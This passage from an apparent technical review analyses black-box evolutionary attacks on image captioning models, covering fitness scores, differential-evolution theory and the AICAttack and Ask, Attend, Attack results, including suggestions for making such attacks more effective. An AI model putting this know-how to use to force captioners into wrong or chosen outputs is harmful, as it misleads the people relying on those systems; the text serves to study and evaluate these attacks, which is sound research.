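A similarity of 0.82 is only halfway from the floor to an exact match. The floor varies between images and targets, with a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.09.

Longer captions can raise it much further. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) compared detailed image descriptions using Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, and found an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.88 between two descriptions. An attacker who used this measure to score paragraph-length captions would have to work within a narrow band near 1.

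### Plateaus and ties

All of these formulas give the same score to two images that produce the same caption, and many perturbations leave the caption unchanged. Suppose that at one point in the caption the decoder gives "cat" a probability of 0.62 and "dog" 0.21. A perturbation that changes these to 0.45 and 0.38 brings the image much closer to a wrong caption, but "cat" is still the most likely word, so the caption and its fitness stay the same. Every image is surrounded by a plateau, a region in which all perturbations have equal fitness.

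Word-overlap scores also produce ties between different captions. For example, "a dog runs on the grass" and "a horse runs on the grass" have the same BLEU score against the cat caption. CLIP text similarity mostly avoids these ties because a change in wording usually changes the embedding at least slightly, but images that produce the same caption still get the same score.

The rule for ties therefore affects much of the search. Zeng and colleagues accept children that score the same as their parents in both of their searches, so if all 40 individuals and their 40 trials produce the original caption, every trial survives. The population then drifts without direction, and the fitness score doesn't penalise larger perturbations. The attack also pulls every mutant towards the best individual, and this pull is just as strong when all the individuals tie and the "best" one is an arbitrary choice.

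Drift may even be useful in Zeng and colleagues' word-collecting search, which gathers nouns, verbs and adjectives from the captions of the surviving individuals. The search collected about 90 different words with the theme "animal", compared with 80 with the sentence "a dog is running after a cat". Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the broader meaning of the single word. Another possible reason is that most captions tie at 0 when the theme is one word, so more trials survive and contribute words.

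Li and colleagues describe a strict rule in which a child replaces its parent only if it performs better. This keeps perturbations from growing for no benefit, but the search cannot cross a wide plateau in small steps.

The printed algorithm for AICAttack differs from this description. It records a child as the best attack so far only if the child's BLEU is strictly lower than both the previous best and its parent's. It has no step that restores the parent when the child is worse. If followed literally, the algorithm passes every child to the next generation and uses the comparisons only to select the image it returns. Someone reproducing AICAttack would have to choose between the two versions, which would behave quite differently on a plateau.

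Accepting ties seems the better choice for attacking a captioner, provided that the attacker also limits the perturbation. This conclusion comes from reasoning about how the search works, since neither team compared the two tie rules in an otherwise identical attack.

### What the scores miss

A correct caption can have a lower BLEU score than a wrong one. "A kitten is running across a lawn" describes the cat picture correctly, but shares only the word "a" with the reference and has a BLEU-2 of 0. "A dog runs on the grass" gets the animal wrong and scores 0.71. An untargeted attack that minimises BLEU would keep the image that produced the correct caption and discard the one that caused the error.

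The same problem affects targeted attacks. For the target "a girl is taking pictures by camera", one attack by Zeng and colleagues produced "a girl is using a camera to take pictures", which they rate as a "great" match. This caption shares no four-word sequence with the target, so its BLEU-4 is 0, and its BLEU-2 is only 0.37.

Long captions make BLEU even less reliable. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) compared short and long descriptions from the same general-purpose models. For one of these models, IDEFICS, BLEU-4 fell from 0.37 to 0.11 when the average caption grew from 9 words to 29. A measure of how well the caption fits the image hardly changed, so most of the drop probably came from style rather than errors. If an altered image only makes such a model write longer captions, the lower BLEU score could be mistaken for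 a successful attack.

CLIP text similarity has the opposite weakness, because captions of different scenes can score very high. *Which Negatives Matter?* gives examples in which descriptions of two different sports cars, dirt bikes or white horses have similarities of 0.93 to 0.97. In a targeted attack, a caption with a similarity of 0.95 to the target may therefore be nearly right, or it may be the same kind of sentence with an important detail wrong.

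The encoder also handles sentence structure poorly. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes it as optimised for matching text to images rather than for fine linguistic detail. *VISLA Benchmark* (2024) tests whether text encoders rank a true paraphrase above a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. In some of these comparisons, a standard CLIP encoder did worse than guessing and was right only about 35% of the time.

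Reporting several scores helps only if they have different weaknesses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU can miss meaning and may not match human judgement, so they also report ROUGE, but ROUGE counts n-grams too. Another problem is using the same formula for fitness and for the final result, as AICAttack does with BLEU and Zeng and colleagues do with CLIP similarity. The search may find captions that exploit the formula's weaknesses, and a rival attack with a different objective starts at a disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues' METEOR, BLEU and SPICE results are more independent evidence, since their final search doesn't optimise any of those scores.

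### Agreement with human judgement

Researchers test caption scores by comparing them with people's ratings of the same captions. Sarto and colleagues collected such results for many scores, and *VCRScore* (2025) reports a separate comparison. In the table below, a correlation of 1 would mean that the score ranks captions exactly as people do. The last column shows results from FOIL, a test that replaces one word of a correct caption with a wrong one and records how often the original scores higher. Guessing would give 50%.

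| Score | Rank correlation (Sarto and colleagues) | Rank correlation (*VCRScore*) | Correct caption preferred (FOIL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.17 | 66.2% |
| ROUGE | 0.32 | 0.39 | 54.6% |
| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.38 | 70.1% |
| SPICE | 0.45 | 0.35 | 75.5% |
| CLIPScore | 0.51 | 0.51 | 87.2% |

The two correlation columns use different statistics and different captions, so only their rankings can be compared, not their values. BLEU ranks last in both. *Rigel* (2026) notes that the older metrics often agree only weakly with human judgments, especially on correct captions with unusual wording. The FOIL results matter most for an attacker who wants to change one object, and ROUGE is barely better than guessing on that test.

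Zeng and colleagues calculate fitness by comparing two captions, unlike CLIPScore, which compares a caption with an image. An untargeted attacker could instead use CLIPScore as the fitness by comparing each new caption with the clean photograph, and would then not need a reference caption.

*On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence on comparing two captions. It reports how well the encoders' similarity scores correlate with human ratings of pairs of COCO captions. The correlations were 0.67 to 0.69 for CLIP's text encoders and 0.67 to 0.70 for BERT and its relatives, which learn from text alone. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, however, CLIP's encoders scored 0.28 to 0.34 and the BERT group 0.58 to 0.66. CLIP text similarity is therefore a reasonable guide to whether two captions have the same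 topic, but a poor guide to whether a caption is well formed.

Much higher correlations have been published, but usually for whole systems rather than single sentences. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and human ratings of five sets of translations, and Anderson and colleagues report 0.88 for SPICE across captioning systems. Averaging over many sentences removes most of a score's errors on individual sentences. On one set of Chinese-to-English translations, METEOR correlated at 0.96 with human ratings of systems but only 0.33 with human ratings of single sentences. Sentence-level correlation is the relevant measure for an evolutionary attack, which scores one sentence at a time.

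A newer option is to ask a large language model to compare the captions. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which tests a defence for CLIP, prompts the model for a similarity score from 0 to 1 and tells it to ignore phrasing and minor details. This would handle the kitten caption well. As a fitness score, though, it would create more ties because it ignores small differences, and every new caption would need a call to a second model.

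### What word probabilities would add

An attacker who can see probabilities can tell apart images that produce the same caption. For a targeted attack, a natural fitness is the log probability of the wanted caption:

fitness = Σₜ log p(wanted word t | image, wanted words before t)

A higher score is better. As in GenAttack, the logarithm magnifies small gains early on. The fitness can rise even while the captioner still produces its original sentence. Almost every perturbation changes the sum slightly, so ties are rare and selection can tell candidates apart from the first generation. The formula also measures progress towards the exact target wording, without using BLEU or CLIP to judge the meaning.

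A score-based attacker's options depend on which probabilities the service returns. The probabilities of the words in the caption are enough for an untargeted attack. In the earlier example, the attacker could tell that the perturbation was working because the probability of "cat" fell from 0.62 to 0.45. Calculating the sum above also requires probabilities for words that the captioner hasn't produced. If the service lists a few alternatives for each word, that would help a targeted attacker once the wanted word is among them. Until then, the attacker would still have to compare sentences.

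## What theory says about population size and convergence

For a fixed number of queries, a larger population means fewer generations. Theory can help show when a larger population is worth having fewer generations, although most results concern simple numerical functions rather than captioning models.

### The chance of a lucky start

Lin and colleagues give a direct argument for using a population. Suppose a single random perturbation has probability p of landing in the region where the attack succeeds. It misses with probability 1 − p, and K independent perturbations all miss with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

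1 − (1 − p)^K

This is larger than p whenever K is above 1 and p is neither 0 nor 1. The table shows the result for p = 0.001.

| Random candidates (K) | Chance of at least one success | Chance divided by queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.100% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.098% |
| 400 | 33% | 0.082% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 0.025% |

The theorem doesn't account for the number of queries, which grows K-fold. The last column falls because a large batch often contains several successes when the attacker needs only one. An attacker who submits random images one at a time and stops at the first success keeps the full 0.1% chance of success per query, and needs 1,000 queries on average. By this argument, a population is no better than random guessing, except that it saves time if the attacker can submit all the images at once.

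Lin and colleagues use the theorem to explain why their attack, CoEvoAttack, can beat a gradient attack that follows a single path. But the formula compares many random starting points with one, so a gradient attacker who restarted K times would have the same advantage.

The formula also applies only to the starting population, because it requires independent candidates. Children share parents, so by the tenth generation the 40 individuals may be much better than random guesses, or so alike that testing all of them is little better than testing one. For a targeted caption, p may also be far below 0.001. When p is tiny, the formula is close to K × p, so if p is one in a billion, 40 candidates succeed about four times in 100 million. An attack that works under those conditions succeeds because of breeding and selection, which the theorem doesn't cover.

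### What it means that the best fitness never gets worse

Lin and colleagues also prove that the best fitness found so far never gets worse if the attacker keeps the best perturbation. This holds however irregularly the captioner behaves, because adding items to a list can't make its best item worse. In CoEvoAttack, the guarantee covers only the attacker's record of the best perturbation, since later steps can still damage the copies in the population. In DE, it covers every individual, because a child replaces its parent only if it is at least as fit.

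This guarantee is weak because it only ensures that the best fitness levels off, which could happen at any value. A search that starts at a CLIP distance of 0.36 from the target caption and stays there for 50 generations satisfies it, and so does random guessing. Lin and colleagues say they deliberately avoid claiming global optimality.

Proving that a search reaches the optimum requires a stronger condition. *Differential Evolution: Theoretical Results on Convergence and Parameter Choosing* (Resende, 2020), a mathematics dissertation, takes this condition from earlier work by Rudolph. Whatever the current population, the next generation must have at least a fixed positive probability δ of coming within a chosen distance of the best possible fitness, and the search must keep any solution that does. The probability that the search has not come this close after t generations is then at most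 (1 − δ)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. This is the same calculation as before, with generations in place of candidates.

Random search meets this condition, provided it draws new points from the whole search space and keeps the improvements. Standard DE doesn't, because the differences within its current population limit which points it can reach. Resende illustrates this with a function designed by Hu and co-authors, where lower values are better. In one version, x runs from −0.2 to 10, and the optimum is at the bottom of a narrow valley at x = −0.1. From x = 0 the function slopes gently down to the right, towards a plateau that is nearly as good as the optimum.

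Suppose every individual starts between 5 and 10. With F = 0.7, the lowest possible mutant is 5 + 0.7(5 − 10) = 1.5, which is outside the valley. Selection also rejects any mutant below 5, because it is worse than its parent. The population therefore never gets closer to the valley, however many generations the search runs.

Population size matters in this example because a larger population is less likely to start badly, at least in one dimension. If the starting points are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 10, the chance that all of them lie above 5 is 1 in 16 for four individuals and about 1 in a trillion for 40.

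*The classic differential evolution algorithm and its convergence properties* (Knobloch, Mlýnek and Srb, 2017) likewise concludes that standard DE doesn't generally guarantee reaching the global minimum, and proposes a modification. *Differential Evolution: A survey of theoretical analyses* (Opara and Arabas, 2019) lists other remedies, such as restarting part of the population at intervals. It adds that such guarantees usually have little practical value because reaching the optimum may take prohibitively long. Convergence proofs also exist for DE with an infinite population, but an infinite population spread over the whole search space contains the optimum before the first generation.

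### How diversity grows or shrinks

DE depends on differences between individuals, and Zaharie worked out how mutation and crossover change this diversity when there is no selection. The measure is the variance of one coordinate across the population: the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Opara and Arabas give the result for the basic form of DE, with random mutation and binomial crossover. On average, one generation multiplies the variance by

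c = 1 + 2·CR·F² − 2·CR/NP + CR²/NP

The term 2·CR·F² is the variance that the scaled differences add. The two terms with NP together give a small loss of variance, because the algorithm draws starting points for its mutants at random and so uses some individuals twice and misses others.

With F = 0.7, CR = 0.7 and NP = 40, the settings of Zeng and colleagues, this gives

c = 1 + 0.686 − 0.035 + 0.012 = 1.66

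Without selection, the variance therefore grows by about 66% per generation. Setting c to 1 gives the critical scale factor, below which diversity shrinks even before selection removes anything:

F_crit = √((1 − CR/2)/NP)

For the same CR and NP this is 0.13, far below 0.7. Population size has little effect on the growth, since c would be 1.68 with 400 individuals and 1.53 with only six. If these were the only considerations, there would be no reason to use more than 40.

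The formula covers random mutation, which Zeng and colleagues use only in their word-collecting search. Their main attack uses current-to-best mutation. The survey by Opara and Arabas includes a conversion between types of mutation, and it implies that current-to-best multiplies the variance of the mutants by about

(1 − F)² + 2F²

With F = 0.7 this is 0.09 + 0.98 = 1.07, so the pull towards the best individual cancels nearly all the growth. The break-even point is F = 2/3, and at F = 0.6 the factor would be 0.88. The main attack's F is therefore just above the value below which its mutants would lose diversity. Opara and Arabas also print a version of this condition without the first square, which would put the break-even point at 0.5. The square is needed because multiplying values by 1 − F multiplies their variance by (1 − F)². Crossover adds some variance whenever the best individual's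 value is far from the average, because it mixes mutants with parents.

Selection usually reduces diversity, so the safe value of F is higher in practice. Zhang and Sanderson studied random mutation without crossover on a quadratic function, assuming a large population. Opara and Arabas report that this analysis gave a critical F of about 0.68 far from the minimum and 0.48 close to it. Both values are much higher than the 0.11 that Zaharie's formula gives for 40 individuals when CR is 1.

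Zaharie's formula leaves out selection, which is unrealistic for most problems but fits a caption plateau, where all scores tie. Zeng and colleagues' word-collecting search accepts ties, so every child survives there and the formula describes the whole process. Growing by a factor of 1.66 per generation, the variance would be about 160 times its starting value after ten generations, and the typical pixel change would be about 13 times as large. The perturbation would soon exceed any reasonable budget unless the attacker clipped or rescaled it. If the search rejected ties, the variance would not change.

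### Premature convergence and stagnation

Resende reports that most of Zaharie's test runs with F below the critical value converged prematurely, meaning that the individuals became nearly identical around a poor solution. Calling a run prematurely converged is partly a judgement, because a run that has nearly stopped improving may instead be approaching a good solution very slowly.

Stagnation, where the population stays diverse but stops improving, has a different cause. *A study on scale factor/crossover interaction in distributed differential evolution*, citing work by Lampinen and Zelinka from 2000, attributes it to the limited number of moves a population allows. The search gets stuck if none of those moves leads to an improvement.

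With random mutation and no crossover, a parent's mutant depends only on which three other individuals the algorithm picks and in what order. With four individuals there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible mutants per parent, with six there are 60, and with 40 there are 54,834. If every possible mutant is worse than its parent, the population never changes.

Resende observed such dead ends on the sphere function, the sum of the squared variables, which has its minimum at zero. Resende ran each setting 100 times for 100 generations, with F = 0.75. When every trial changed all 32 variables, 74, 98 and 97 of the 100 runs reached a dead end at the three population sizes tested. Resende recorded none when trials changed 28 variables or fewer, because there are then many ways to choose which variables change.

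Crossover makes a strict dead end very unlikely in an image attack. Each of 196,608 values can come from either the mutant or the parent, so one mutant can produce an enormous number of different trials. But a search can stagnate long before it runs out of new trials. If only one trial in a million is an improvement, a run of 2,040 queries will almost certainly not find one.

A larger population slows the random loss of variety and gives DE more differences between individuals from which to build trials. But it doesn't necessarily make a given trial more likely to succeed, and the low chance of success is the main difficulty when there are many variables.

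### Forty individuals and 196,608 variables

A common rule for DE bases the population size on the number of variables. According to Resende, one of the papers in which Storn and Price introduced the method recommends ten individuals per variable. The one-pixel attack on image classifiers has five variables, so it would need 50 individuals under this rule, and Su and colleagues used 400. The captioner attack of Zeng and colleagues would need 1,966,080, and scoring the starting population alone would take nearly two million queries. They used 40 individuals, about one for every 4,900 variables.

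Later work gives some support to small populations. Resende cites an article arguing that problems with many variables need populations smaller than the number of variables, because the amount of computation would otherwise grow too fast. The same article argues that a better choice of F may compensate for the small population. Opara and Arabas note that small populations, or ones that change size during the run, often improve performance. They also say that population size has received less attention than any other DE setting, and that theorists often avoid the question by assuming an infinite population. The ten-per-variable rule is therefore weak evidence that 40 is too few.

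Resende and Takahashi (2023), in *Contributions to Dynamic Analysis of Differential Evolution Algorithms*, derive formulas for the probability that a trial improves on its parent, and Resende's dissertation works them out for the sphere function. The calculation assumes random mutation and individuals scattered uniformly around the minimum. Because DE considers only which fitness value is better, not by how much, the result also holds for any function that always increases with distance from its minimum.

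In many dimensions, randomly scattered individuals all lie at nearly the same distance from the minimum. A mutant combines three of them, and its squared distance from the minimum is on average 1 + 2F² times theirs, or 1.98 times with F = 0.7. After crossover with CR = 0.7, the trial's squared distance is about 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.98 = 1.69 times its parent's. The variance grows by almost the same factor, for the same reason. The random differences that keep the population diverse also move nearly every trial further from the minimum.

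With few variables, some trials still improve by chance. As the number of variables grows, Resende's upper bound on the probability of an improvement falls exponentially. With these settings, each added variable multiplies the bound by about 0.96. The combined factor is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 1,000 variables and less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ for 196,608.

A larger population barely helps. Resende shows that NP individuals raise the chance of at least one improvement in a generation by at most a factor of NP. Evaluating them also takes NP queries, so the expected number of improvements per query stays the same, which agrees with the lucky-start calculation. Of these results, this one comes closest to answering when a larger population is worth the extra queries.

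The captioner attack works, although the result, taken literally, would mean that it can't. When the mean change per pixel is limited to 25, the attack raises the average CLIP similarity between ViT-GPT2's caption and the wanted one from 0.64 for clean images to 0.952. This is probably because the attack is a different kind of problem from minimizing the sphere function, which has a single point as its minimum and depends equally on every variable. The attack succeeds anywhere in a region of images that produce the right sentence, and many pixel values may hardly matter. Its difficulty then depends on the number of independent changes the caption responds to, which could be far below 196,608. Neither theory nor the attack results give that number, so a rule based on the pixel count could be wrong by a very large factor.

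The sphere results also suggest changing fewer variables at a time. In Resende's runs with 32 variables, trials that changed four of them reduced the best value to about 35% of its starting level, while trials that changed 28 reduced it only to between 51% and 91%, depending on population size. The captioner attack replaces about 70% of the pixel values in every trial, so a lower crossover rate (CR) may work better. However, Resende cites a recommendation to keep CR below 0.2 when each variable can be optimised separately and above 0.9 when it can't. Pixels that form an object together are more like the second case, which favours a higher CR.

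### Which directions the population can reach

A small population also limits the directions in which DE can move. The weights in random mutation add up to 1, so mutants stay within the population's affine hull, the set of all points that such weighted sums can reach. The hull of two individuals is the line through them, and the hull of three is normally a plane.

The weights in current-to-best mutation are 1 − F for the parent, F for the best individual, and F and −F for the two random ones. They also add up to 1, so neither moving towards the best individual nor running more generations lets the search move in new directions.

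With 40 individuals and random starting noise, the hull has 39 dimensions and captures on average 39/196,608, or about 0.02%, of the squared length of any particular perturbation the attacker might need. With 400 individuals this would rise to 0.2%. Opara and Arabas describe the same limit in statistical terms, saying that the common mutation formulas differ in how far they move but largely keep the search directions already present in the population.

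Crossover breaks out of the hull. Take a one-pixel image and four perturbations, written as changes to red, green and blue:

- x_r1 = (12, 0, 0)
- x_r2 = (0, 12, 0)
- x_r3 = (0, 0, 12)
- parent = (4, 4, 4)

The three changes sum to 12 in each perturbation, so all four perturbations lie in one plane. With F = 0.5, the mutant is (12, 6, −6), which also sums to 12 and stays in the plane. If crossover takes red and green from the mutant and blue from the parent, the trial is (12, 6, 4), which sums to 22 and lies outside the plane. The next generation can use it to form differences that weren't available before.

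Crossover therefore matters more in a full-image attack than its usual description as a way of mixing solutions suggests. It also makes DE depend on how the attacker encodes the image. Opara and Arabas explain that crossover swaps values along the coordinate axes, so rotating the search space changes how the algorithm behaves. Crossover breaks up patterns pixel by pixel if the coordinates are individual colour values, but exchanges bigger pieces if they describe larger shapes or a coarse noise image.

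Even with crossover, the number of queries limits how many directions a search can explore, whatever the population size. A run with 40 individuals and 50 generations submits 2,040 images, which together span at most 2,039 directions, about 1% of the total. A run with 20 individuals and 101 generations has the same limit. A search this short can't build one specific perturbation value by value, so it can succeed only if many different perturbations would work.

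## Experiments on captioning models

Most of the direct evidence on black-box evolutionary attacks against captioners comes from two studies. AICAttack (Li et al., 2024 preprint, later published in Machine Intelligence Research) aims to make a caption wrong in any way. Ask, Attend, Attack (AAA; Zeng et al., NeurIPS 2024) aims to make the captioner produce a sentence the attacker has chosen. Both use differential evolution and attack the Show, Attend and Tell model, but AICAttack changes 500 or 1,000 pixels, while AAA can change the whole image.

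### How AICAttack chooses its pixels

AICAttack first runs the image through a captioning network such as Show, Attend and Tell to get an attention map for each word of the caption. Li and colleagues compare two ways of using these maps to choose which pixels to attack. The sentence-based method, which AICAttack uses, adds up the maps for all the words and keeps the pixels with the highest totals. The word-based method takes the top pixels for each word and combines them.

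The results differ because short grammatical words also have attention maps. For the caption "a cat is sitting in a bathroom sink", the word-based method gives "a", "in" and "is" as many pixels as "cat". In two example photographs, one of a cat and one of a car, the word-based region spread to nearby bottles and parking meters, while the sentence-based region stayed on the cat and the car.

The attack chooses which pixels to alter from the half of the image with the highest totals. The 1,000 altered pixels make up about 0.7% of each of BLIP's larger images. Differential evolution then searches for colour changes of up to 50 in either direction that lower the caption's BLEU score.

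It isn't clear whether the search can move the pixels as well as change their colours. Li and colleagues say in one place that they fix the positions first and then optimise only the colours, but in another that the search covers both. If the positions can change, the attention map may only determine where the search starts, unless the attack also keeps the pixels inside the region.

Li and colleagues don't give the population size they used for AICAttack. They call it "popsize" and describe it as a parameter that can be adapted to different applications. They report that five generations were enough, so one attack would take 6 × NP queries, where NP is the population size. That would be 300 queries with 50 individuals (the number of particles in a rival search they tested) and 2,400 with the 400 individuals of the one-pixel attack. The AICAttack results therefore don't show how large a population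 is worth the extra queries.

### How much AICAttack damaged the captions

In each test, Li and colleagues attacked 500 to 1,000 random images from COCO and Flickr8k, a set of 8,000 photographs with five human captions each. They compared AICAttack with two gradient attacks on captioners, Show-and-Fool and GEM (published by Xu, Wu and colleagues in 2019), and with the one-pixel attack, which they adapted from classifiers. They also ran AICAttack with the word-based region and with randomly chosen pixels. The table shows how far BLEU-2 fell, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

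| | Show, Attend and Tell, COCO | Show, Attend and Tell, Flickr8k | BLIP, COCO | BLIP, Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 before any attack | 0.504 | 0.457 | 0.489 | 0.472 |
| Fall: one-pixel attack | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Fall: Show-and-Fool | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| Fall: GEM | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.093 | 0.079 |
| Fall: random pixels | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Fall: word-based region | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
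| Fall: AICAttack | 0.188 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

AICAttack lowered the BLEU-2 score of Show, Attend and Tell by a little over a third and that of BLIP by about a fifth. Changing one pixel had almost no effect. The comparison is uneven because AICAttack changes at least 500 times as many pixels, but it suggests that the one-pixel results on classifiers of small images don't carry over to captioning models.

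Li and colleagues claim higher attack success rates than earlier methods, but their tables contain only average falls in score. An average fall of 37% could mean that every caption got somewhat worse, or that about a third became completely wrong and the rest didn't change, a difference that would matter a great deal to an attacker.

BLEU may overstate the damage to BLIP. On COCO, BLIP's BLEU-1 fell by 0.060 but its ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.008, so the captions of the altered images contained nearly as many of the reference's words as before. Some of the drop in BLEU-1 may come from extra words or different phrasing. For Show, Attend and Tell, the two scores fell by 0.127 and 0.075, which looks more like real errors.

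The lead over the gradient attacks is also hard to interpret. Show-and-Fool and GEM have access to the victim's weights and try to make it produce a particular sentence. If they had usually forced an unrelated sentence, BLEU-2 would probably have fallen by much more than 0.163 or 0.177. Even random pixels beat both attacks on Show, Attend and Tell. This suggests that both ran under tight limits or far from their best settings, but Li and colleagues don't report the settings they used.

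### Whether the attention map helps

The comparison with random pixels tests the main idea behind AICAttack by keeping the evolutionary search and removing the attention map. In three of the four columns, attention adds only 0.008 or 0.009 to the fall in BLEU-2. In the fourth, BLIP on COCO, it increases the fall from 0.073 to 0.104.

Even this exception doesn't hold for every score. On the same images, the fall in ROUGE-2 was also larger with attention (0.041) than without it (0.020), but the falls in BLEU-1 (0.060 and 0.059) and BLEU-4 (0.066 and 0.062) barely differed. The word-based region lowered BLEU-1 the most, by 0.066. BLEU-2 and ROUGE-2 both depend on matching word pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a clear gain across all the scores would be.

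Li and colleagues give no standard deviations. If the fall in BLEU-2 had a standard deviation of 0.3 across images, its average over 1,000 images would have a standard error of about 0.009, as large as the gap in the other three columns. Attention may well help a little, but we can't establish that from these numbers.

The small gap eases the worry that AICAttack relies on internal information when Show, Attend and Tell is the victim. An attacker who picked pixels at random instead of using the attention map would lose only 0.009 on either dataset, and the attack would then be properly black-box.

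Attention also helped most on COCO with BLIP. This is surprising because the attention map came from Show, Attend and Tell, so it should fit that model best. The cause may be the larger images, since random pixels are more likely to miss a small object in a large picture, or it may be chance.

Li and colleagues also varied the size of the candidate region. The damage fluctuated but tended to grow as the region got larger. They suggest that a narrow region can leave out something the captioner needs. This limits how far attention can shrink the search, because keeping half the image discards only half the possible positions, and keeping much less seems to weaken the attack.

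### Choosing a sentence the captioner can reach

AAA's task is harder because the attacker wants one particular sentence and can see only the model's captions. Its first stage, Ask, is the word-collecting search, which lists theme-related words that the captioner can be made to output. The attacker then writes a target sentence by hand from this list.

The search finds more words when larger perturbations are allowed. For the theme "animal", it found about 90 different words at a mean change of 25 per pixel value, 65 at 15, and 51 at 10. The words were equally relevant to the theme at all three sizes. An attacker who wants a less visible perturbation therefore has fewer words to build a sentence from.

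Zeng and colleagues tested the value of the list with sentences built in different ways from two lists, one for "animal" and one for "photograph".

| Source of the words | Target sentence | Caption after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One list | a bird is flying through air | a bird is flying through the air |
| Both lists | a camera is flying through the air | a man is holding a camera |
| Neither list, but on one of the themes | a giraffe is eating grass | a person is cutting a piece of food |
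| Neither list, and on another theme | a sentence about a hovering helicopter | a man is holding a knife in his hand |

The camera result may be because the two lists are too far apart for one image to combine them, as Zeng and colleagues suggest, or because the captioner's language model is unlikely to produce such an odd sentence. The giraffe and helicopter examples are more informative because both sentences are ordinary, yet the attack failed to produce anything close to them. Whether a target is reachable seems to depend on the starting image, not just on whether the sentence sounds natural. However, Zeng and colleagues show only six examples and rate the matches as "great", "medium" or "bad" without giving a numerical threshold.

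Zeng and colleagues motivate their work with the risk that an attacker could make a model output political slogans or hate speech. The threat they demonstrate is narrower, because AAA works well for sentences made of words that the captioner already uses for slightly different versions of the same photograph, and a slogan would rarely meet that condition.

### Narrowing the search with a heatmap

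The second stage, Attend, estimates which parts of the image matter for the target sentence. The attacker can't see the captioner's attention, so AAA uses a separate classifier, ResNet-50, which sorts images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. CLIP's text encoder finds the category name closest in meaning to the target sentence. Grad-CAM then uses the classifier's gradients to map which regions of the image raise the classifier's score for that category. The attack remains black-box because it doesn't use the captioner's gradients.

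This step reduces a whole sentence to one object. For "a man is looking at a cell phone in a mirror", the closest category might be "mobile phone", and the heatmap would then leave out the man and the mirror. The object may also be absent from the photograph, and then the map can only mark the areas that the classifier rates as most like it.

Zeng and colleagues tried several classifiers on one example, with the target "a woman is holding a pair of shoes", and got very similar heatmaps and final scores. This makes sense because all the classifiers receive the same category name. The similarity suggests that the choice of classifier isn't critical, but it doesn't show that the category is a good summary of the sentence.

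The third stage, Attack, runs the main evolutionary search, with larger starting changes where the heatmap is bright. The heatmap redistributes these changes without reducing their average range. Zeng and colleagues argue that its average value, around 0.3 to 0.4, makes the search space far smaller, but they also divide the size limit by that average, which cancels the reduction. If half the pixels had a weight of 0.1 and half 0.6, the first half would start with 0.29 times the uniform range and the second half with 1.71 times.

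### Results of AAA

Zeng and colleagues attacked ViT-GPT2 and Show, Attend and Tell with images from Flickr30k, a collection of 31,783 photographs. They left out images for which the model's caption had a similarity below 0.7 to the human captions, so the models described the remaining photographs reasonably well. They don't say how many images they attacked.

The table gives METEOR scores between the caption and the target sentence, where a higher score is better for the attacker. The grey-box rows show the stronger of two earlier attacks, which uses the victim's image encoder and queries the model.

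| | ViT-GPT2, mean change 25 | ViT-GPT2, mean change 15 | Show, Attend and Tell, mean change 25 | Show, Attend and Tell, mean change 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Grey-box attack, outside encoder | 0.221 | 0.211 | 0.219 | 0.245 |
| Grey-box attack, victim's encoder | 0.433 | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.375 |
| AAA without reachable words | 0.398 | 0.378 | 0.364 | 0.341 |
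| AAA without the heatmap | 0.541 | 0.461 | 0.642 | 0.438 |
| AAA | 0.696 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 0.617 |

AAA has the highest score in every column, despite having less access than the grey-box attacks. This is partly because the grey-box attacks use an image generator to turn the target sentence into a picture, then alter the photograph so that the victim's encoder represents it similarly to that picture. The captioner may describe the generated picture differently from the target sentence, in which case even a perfect match would give the wrong caption. In one example, the target was "a man is watching tv", but the captioner described the generated picture as a man on a chair next to a fire hydrant.

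AAA avoids this problem by comparing the captions themselves. A grey-box attacker could also reduce the problem by generating several pictures, submitting each to the captioner and keeping one that already gets the right caption. Zeng and colleagues compare AAA only with the published attacks, so part of its lead may come from a weakness in those attacks that is easy to fix.

AAA's lead over the grey-box attack depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. On ViT-GPT2, at a mean change of 25, AAA reached a CLIP text similarity of 0.952, against 0.832 for the grey-box attack. At a mean change of 15, the scores were 0.851 and 0.824. Clean images averaged 0.64, and from that baseline AAA covered about 87% of the distance to an exact match at 25 but only 59% at 15. The tighter limit had little effect on the grey-box attack, which covered 53% at 25 and 51% at 15.

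Zeng and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and averaged the best performance from each run. Their description leaves unclear whether "best" means the best individual in the final population or the best result among several images. The first would be a fair measure, because an attacker would use that individual, but the second would make the scores too optimistic.

The standard deviations are large, at 0.21 for both AAA and the grey-box attack on ViT-GPT2 at 25. If they were calculated over ten runs, the METEOR difference of 0.26 is nearly three times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it. At 15, the difference of 0.15 is only about 1.3 times its standard error. For Show, Attend and Tell at 25, the difference is more than five times its standard error.

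The standard deviation of 0.29 that Zeng and colleagues give for AAA's average CLIP similarity of 0.952 can't be right. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average have a standard deviation of at most about 0.21, which they reach only if every caption scores either 0 or 1.

### What each stage contributes

Without the list of reachable words, AAA's METEOR score on ViT-GPT2 at 25 drops from 0.696 to 0.398, slightly below the grey-box attack's 0.433. AAA also scores lower than the grey-box attack on BLEU and CLIP similarity, but still scores higher on SPICE, at 0.412 against 0.350. The standard deviations exceed 0.2, so the two attacks are best regarded as roughly equal.

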